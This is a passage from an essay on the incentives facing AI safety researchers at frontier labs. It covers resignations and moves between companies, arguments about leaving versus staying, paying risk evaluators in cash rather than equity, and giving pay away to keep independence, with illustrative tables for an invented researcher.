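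In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes drafting 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules for Google to offer instead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed the draft to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Google then signed a deal that reportedly had even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. After that, Turner wrote, "I just couldn't do any more work."

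He also thought the deal undermined a common reason for staying, that concerned employees can steer a company from inside. He asked when they would ever win a binding condition if they couldn't get one into that contract. His evidence comes from one contract, and he acknowledges a case that points the other way, in which Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

Turner does not give his salary, his savings or the unvested equity he lost. He may have been able to live on vested Alphabet shares, but he doesn't mention any. He says that he was unemployed, had not joined another AI company and had not found the decision hard. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and he notes that researchers who move between AI companies usually get a huge bonus. In the same month, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving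 DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Axios.

He lists equity, friendships at work and a self-image tied to the company among the things that bias someone trying to influence it from a senior position. He also guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, so he concentrated on persuading its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to threaten to leave. He thought a coalition of several senior people would be easier to break up, because Google could offer them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and a few might accept. A company that learns of a conditional pledge can likewise make leaving more expensive before the pledge takes effect.

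Dean left Google later that summer. Turner welcomed this but said no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI.

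Carlsmith thought working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help. The work suited his background in philosophy, and he wanted to see firsthand how companies build the systems he had long written about. He thought technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He believed Anthropic did more good than harm, but said he could justify working there even if it didn't, as long as his own work did good.

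He accepted some of the arguments against joining Anthropic. The company already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticise it. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. If he could no longer write as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

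Carlsmith planned to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments modest enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He recognised that equity might still distort his judgement. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all, given that his work might one day lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe.

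Carlsmith replied that he would accept the equity for now and might give it up later. He wanted to donate some of it, but he also listed personal reasons for taking it, including security, helping his family, possibly having children, and being able to choose his next job or fund his own projects. The equity could give him enough money to quit, but it could also give him a reason to stay until it vests.

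The size of his pay rise is not public. One commenter estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, but withdrew a figure for Open Philanthropy because it covered only one of the organisation's two legal entities.

Another Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that equity hardly affected their decisions. They thought they were much more biased by their colleagues, their secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing what was going on. A reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to believe the claim about equity. That seems right, but the other biases matter too, and changing how a company pays its staff would leave most of them in place.

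### Who replaces a safety researcher who leaves

In 2026, Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, proposed a pledge for safety staff who stay at AI companies. They would promise not to work on making AI more capable, and to take on a project, even one described as safety work, only if they thought it would do more good than harm. They would also resist the promotions and respect that come with more commercial work, and stay in touch with people outside the companies who could criticise their plans. Gao said he had followed roughly these rules for his five years at OpenAI. He thought some safety work at AI companies was worthwhile but that the average project probably did harm.

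One commenter thought that the pledge would achieve little and that safety staff should just quit, because they help their companies advance whatever they work on. Another replied that when someone on the safety staff quits, the company hires a replacement who is slightly less competent and much less worried about risk. The second commenter argued that if many had left earlier, recent incidents with AI agents would have happened about a year later, at companies more inclined to hide them. They guessed that an exodus of worried staff would slow AI by 1% and reduce the field's awareness of the risks by 10%.

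These numbers are illustrative, and the critic objected to the comparison behind them because a researcher who leaves can still put the same effort into speaking publicly or organising against the company. The critic thought Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying.

The critic's main example of safety work that backfired was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Researchers presented it as a way to make AI systems follow human wishes, but it also made those systems much more useful as products and, in the critic's view, sped up the AI race. The defender of staying answered that the same will be true of most methods for controlling AI, so anyone who refuses to contribute to capabilities will contribute little to safety. The critic agreed and concluded that society should slow down both kinds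 of work.

The same disagreement appears in older posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that people who join a leading company intending to do only safety research misunderstand the company's priorities. A commenter on the 2024 post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked whether the companies should then fill their safety jobs with less capable or less worried people. The author first replied that it depended on the work, and that other industries make machines safe by first narrowing what the machines are for. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't help a safety researcher judge whether their replacement would be worse.

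Whether a safety researcher should leave depends heavily on their replacement. For example, if the replacement reduces risk 80% as much as the leaver did, the company loses a fifth of the leaver's contribution, so leaving is worthwhile if the leaver achieves more than a fifth as much outside. If the replacement is only 10% as effective, the leaver must achieve more than 90% as much outside. Replacement also weakens the argument for quitting to avoid speeding up AI, because a new employee may advance the company's models just as fast.

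A funder would therefore gain most by helping people whose technical skills are hard to replace but whose caution is not. Many of them probably work on capabilities rather than safety. In another discussion, a sceptic asked what would stop companies from hiring replacements, since so many people wanted these jobs. Someone who wanted to help such researchers leave replied that replacing a skilled person with a new hire would still slow a company down. The sceptic is probably right about most engineers, but the enormous sums that companies pay for a few researchers suggest that those few are hard to replace.

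Researchers could test several of these claims. They could compare people who leave safety jobs with their replacements, including their views on risk and what they work on. They could trace how much safety research ends up in commercial products, and what former employees achieve outside. They could also check whether companies report fewer incidents, or delay fewer releases for safety reasons, after losing many safety staff. This last comparison would be hard to interpret because people may leave when a company is already becoming careless. No one appears to have published any of these studies.

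Until someone does, a general offer to pay safety staff to quit is hard to justify, and so is the view that they should always stay. Carlsmith could hardly have shaped Claude's constitution as directly from outside Anthropic, while Turner felt unable to do any more work at DeepMind. Support for a particular person with a specific plan, as in Rishub Jain's case, is easier to defend, especially if their company had shown little interest in that work.

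### Paying risk evaluators in cash

If some safety researchers should stay, companies could change how they pay them. In September 2024, the LessWrong post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposed cash pay for the people who judge whether new models are safe to build and release. It argued that this would remove an extreme conflict of interest. These evaluators' shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so they could lose a lot of money by raising the alarm when their job requires it.

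Suppose the company paid the invented researcher from earlier sections $1 million a year in cash, instead of a $400,000 salary and $600,000 a year in shares. The table compares the two arrangements at month 24, again assuming that the researcher would spend two years at a nonprofit on a $180,000 salary. It also assumes that the researcher has sold no shares if paid partly in shares, and has bought none if paid only in cash.

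| | Salary and shares | All cash |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving, share price unchanged | $1.64 million | $1.64 million |
| Cost of leaving, share price doubled | $2.84 million | $1.64 million |
| Cost of a warning that cuts the original share price by 10% | $240,000 | $0 |

If the share price has not changed, a researcher paid in cash gives up as much future pay by leaving as one paid in shares. But a rising share price does not increase the loss for the researcher paid in cash, who also has the money already earned without waiting for a tender offer or the end of a lock-up.

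Paying evaluators in cash would not remove every financial reason to keep quiet. As Carlsmith pointed out in the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, someone on a cash salary may still avoid annoying people who could take it away. Executives also hold far more equity than evaluators and have more say over what the company does. Cash pay might make evaluators' warnings more honest, but the executives who decide whether to act on them would still lose money by stopping a release.

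### Whether evaluators should have something to lose

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, set out the strongest objection he knew to special pay for evaluators. If evaluators own shares like everyone else, a warning that could shut the company down also costs them money, so colleagues have more reason to believe it. Special pay might also mark evaluators as members of a rival "AI safety" group, and colleagues may be readier to accept an expensive decision from someone they see as an ordinary employee.

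The reply was that a company should act on an objective estimate of the risk, preferably under rules it has set in advance. If its response depends on how loyal evaluators seem or how much money they stand to lose, its system for managing risk is already broken. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't expect companies to manage risk that well. He thought a key question was whether evaluators fail to raise the alarm or companies fail to listen. Equity makes evaluators less likely to raise the alarm, but might make companies more likely to listen to them.

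Despite the objection, Greenblatt thought companies should pay risk evaluators in cash. He would have been happier with equity if he had been confident that all evaluators were incorruptible altruists, but he noted that a sacrifice is a weaker signal if everybody knows the person does not care about money. His conclusion seems right, because the credibility of a warning does not matter if the evaluator never gives it. It also fits the doubts about Coxon's lost shares, which were evidence of his sincerity but not of the danger.

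According to a later discussion, a speaker with no shares is more convincing to outsiders, who may suspect hype, while an employee with shares can tell colleagues that a delay will hurt the employee's own equity as much as theirs. The best case for giving evaluators equity is that they mainly have to convince people inside the company. However, evaluators paid in cash could still persuade colleagues with good evidence, and the public would have more reason to trust them.

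Commenters suggested other forms of pay. One proposal was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then give them a huge prize. That would exclude anyone without other income, and those who did work unpaid might be getting rewards from somewhere else. Another was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought the world enormous benefits. This would reward caution, but someone would have to decide when AI had met that standard, perhaps many years later.

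### Whether companies can afford it

One commenter estimated in 2024 that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 1,000 such people with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and that OpenAI could probably raise another $600 million a year.

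At those rates, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. Even $1 million each would total $50 million, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic raised when it listed. Cost is therefore a weak objection to paying a small group in cash, but a stronger one to removing equity from all technical and policy staff, as another commenter preferred.

Deciding who belongs to the group is harder, because many people contribute to a safety judgement, including researchers who test models only occasionally. A company would have to name those responsible, which would be useful in itself. But if evaluators had to give up equity when they took the job and got it back when they moved to another team, people might be reluctant to move in either direction.

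Carlsmith worried that if safety staff gave up their equity and got nothing in return, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable. Researchers who cared about both safety and money might then choose capabilities work. Replacing the equity with cash would avoid this only if total pay stayed about the same. When a share price rises as fast as Anthropic's did, even a fair cash offer leaves evaluators with far less than colleagues who kept their equity.

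No leading AI company appears to have adopted cash-only pay for its safety staff. Carlsmith wrote about it as a hypothetical policy in November 2025, when he was accepting equity for safety-related work at Anthropic. DeepMind also offers equity in its 2026 advertisements for research jobs. A company could have made a private arrangement with a few individuals, but none has announced one.

### Giving pay away to stay independent

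Employees could reduce the influence of equity on them without waiting for their company to act. In the discussion of Gao's pledge, one commenter suggested that staff donate part of their pay to AI safety to make up for any harm their work did. The commenter thought 10% from everyone might greatly increase spending on safety, while another person guessed that the right share was about 100% on average. Gao doubted that donations could be neatly matched to harms, because some harms are very difficult to express in dollars.

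Another participant objected that someone who joins an AI company to work on safety, then donates to safety organisations, is betting twice on the same strategy. If the strategy is mistaken, the gifts may add to the harm. Supporting work that protects against that mistake, such as efforts to slow the companies down, would be a better offset.

Donations can also make it harder to quit. A commenter argued that people who fund causes they care about have a reason to keep earning and to do whatever the company asks. As with matched donations, the causes lose money when the donor leaves. The commenter proposed instead that staff give everything they earn above about $100,000 a year to a random charity they consider ineffective, in effect "burning" it.

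For the invented researcher on $1 million a year, this would reverse the incentive:

| Yearly effect of moving to a nonprofit on $180,000 | Researcher's own income | Favoured causes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all pay | Falls by $820,000 | No change |
| Gives pay above $100,000 to favoured causes | Rises by $80,000 | Lose $900,000 |
| Gives pay above $100,000 to a random charity | Rises by $80,000 | No change |

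The table assumes that the researcher stops giving after leaving, and it ignores tax. American rules limit how much income people can offset with charitable gifts, so the researcher might owe tax on money they had already given away. They would also save little, and might need a bridging grant to leave despite having earned millions. The promise would have to cover shares as they vest, since a researcher who could keep the shares would still have a strong reason to stay.

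Few people are likely to volunteer. The researcher would be wasting $900,000 a year that could pay for several safety researchers elsewhere, and Carlsmith's reasons for taking equity show how much even a worried employee may value the money. The Anthropic employee who played down the influence of equity had considered committing all of theirs to donations or refusing to take possession of it, mainly to show outsiders they were unbiased. An employee in that discussion had made a binding pledge of half their equity, the most Anthropic would match, and expected to donate most of the rest.
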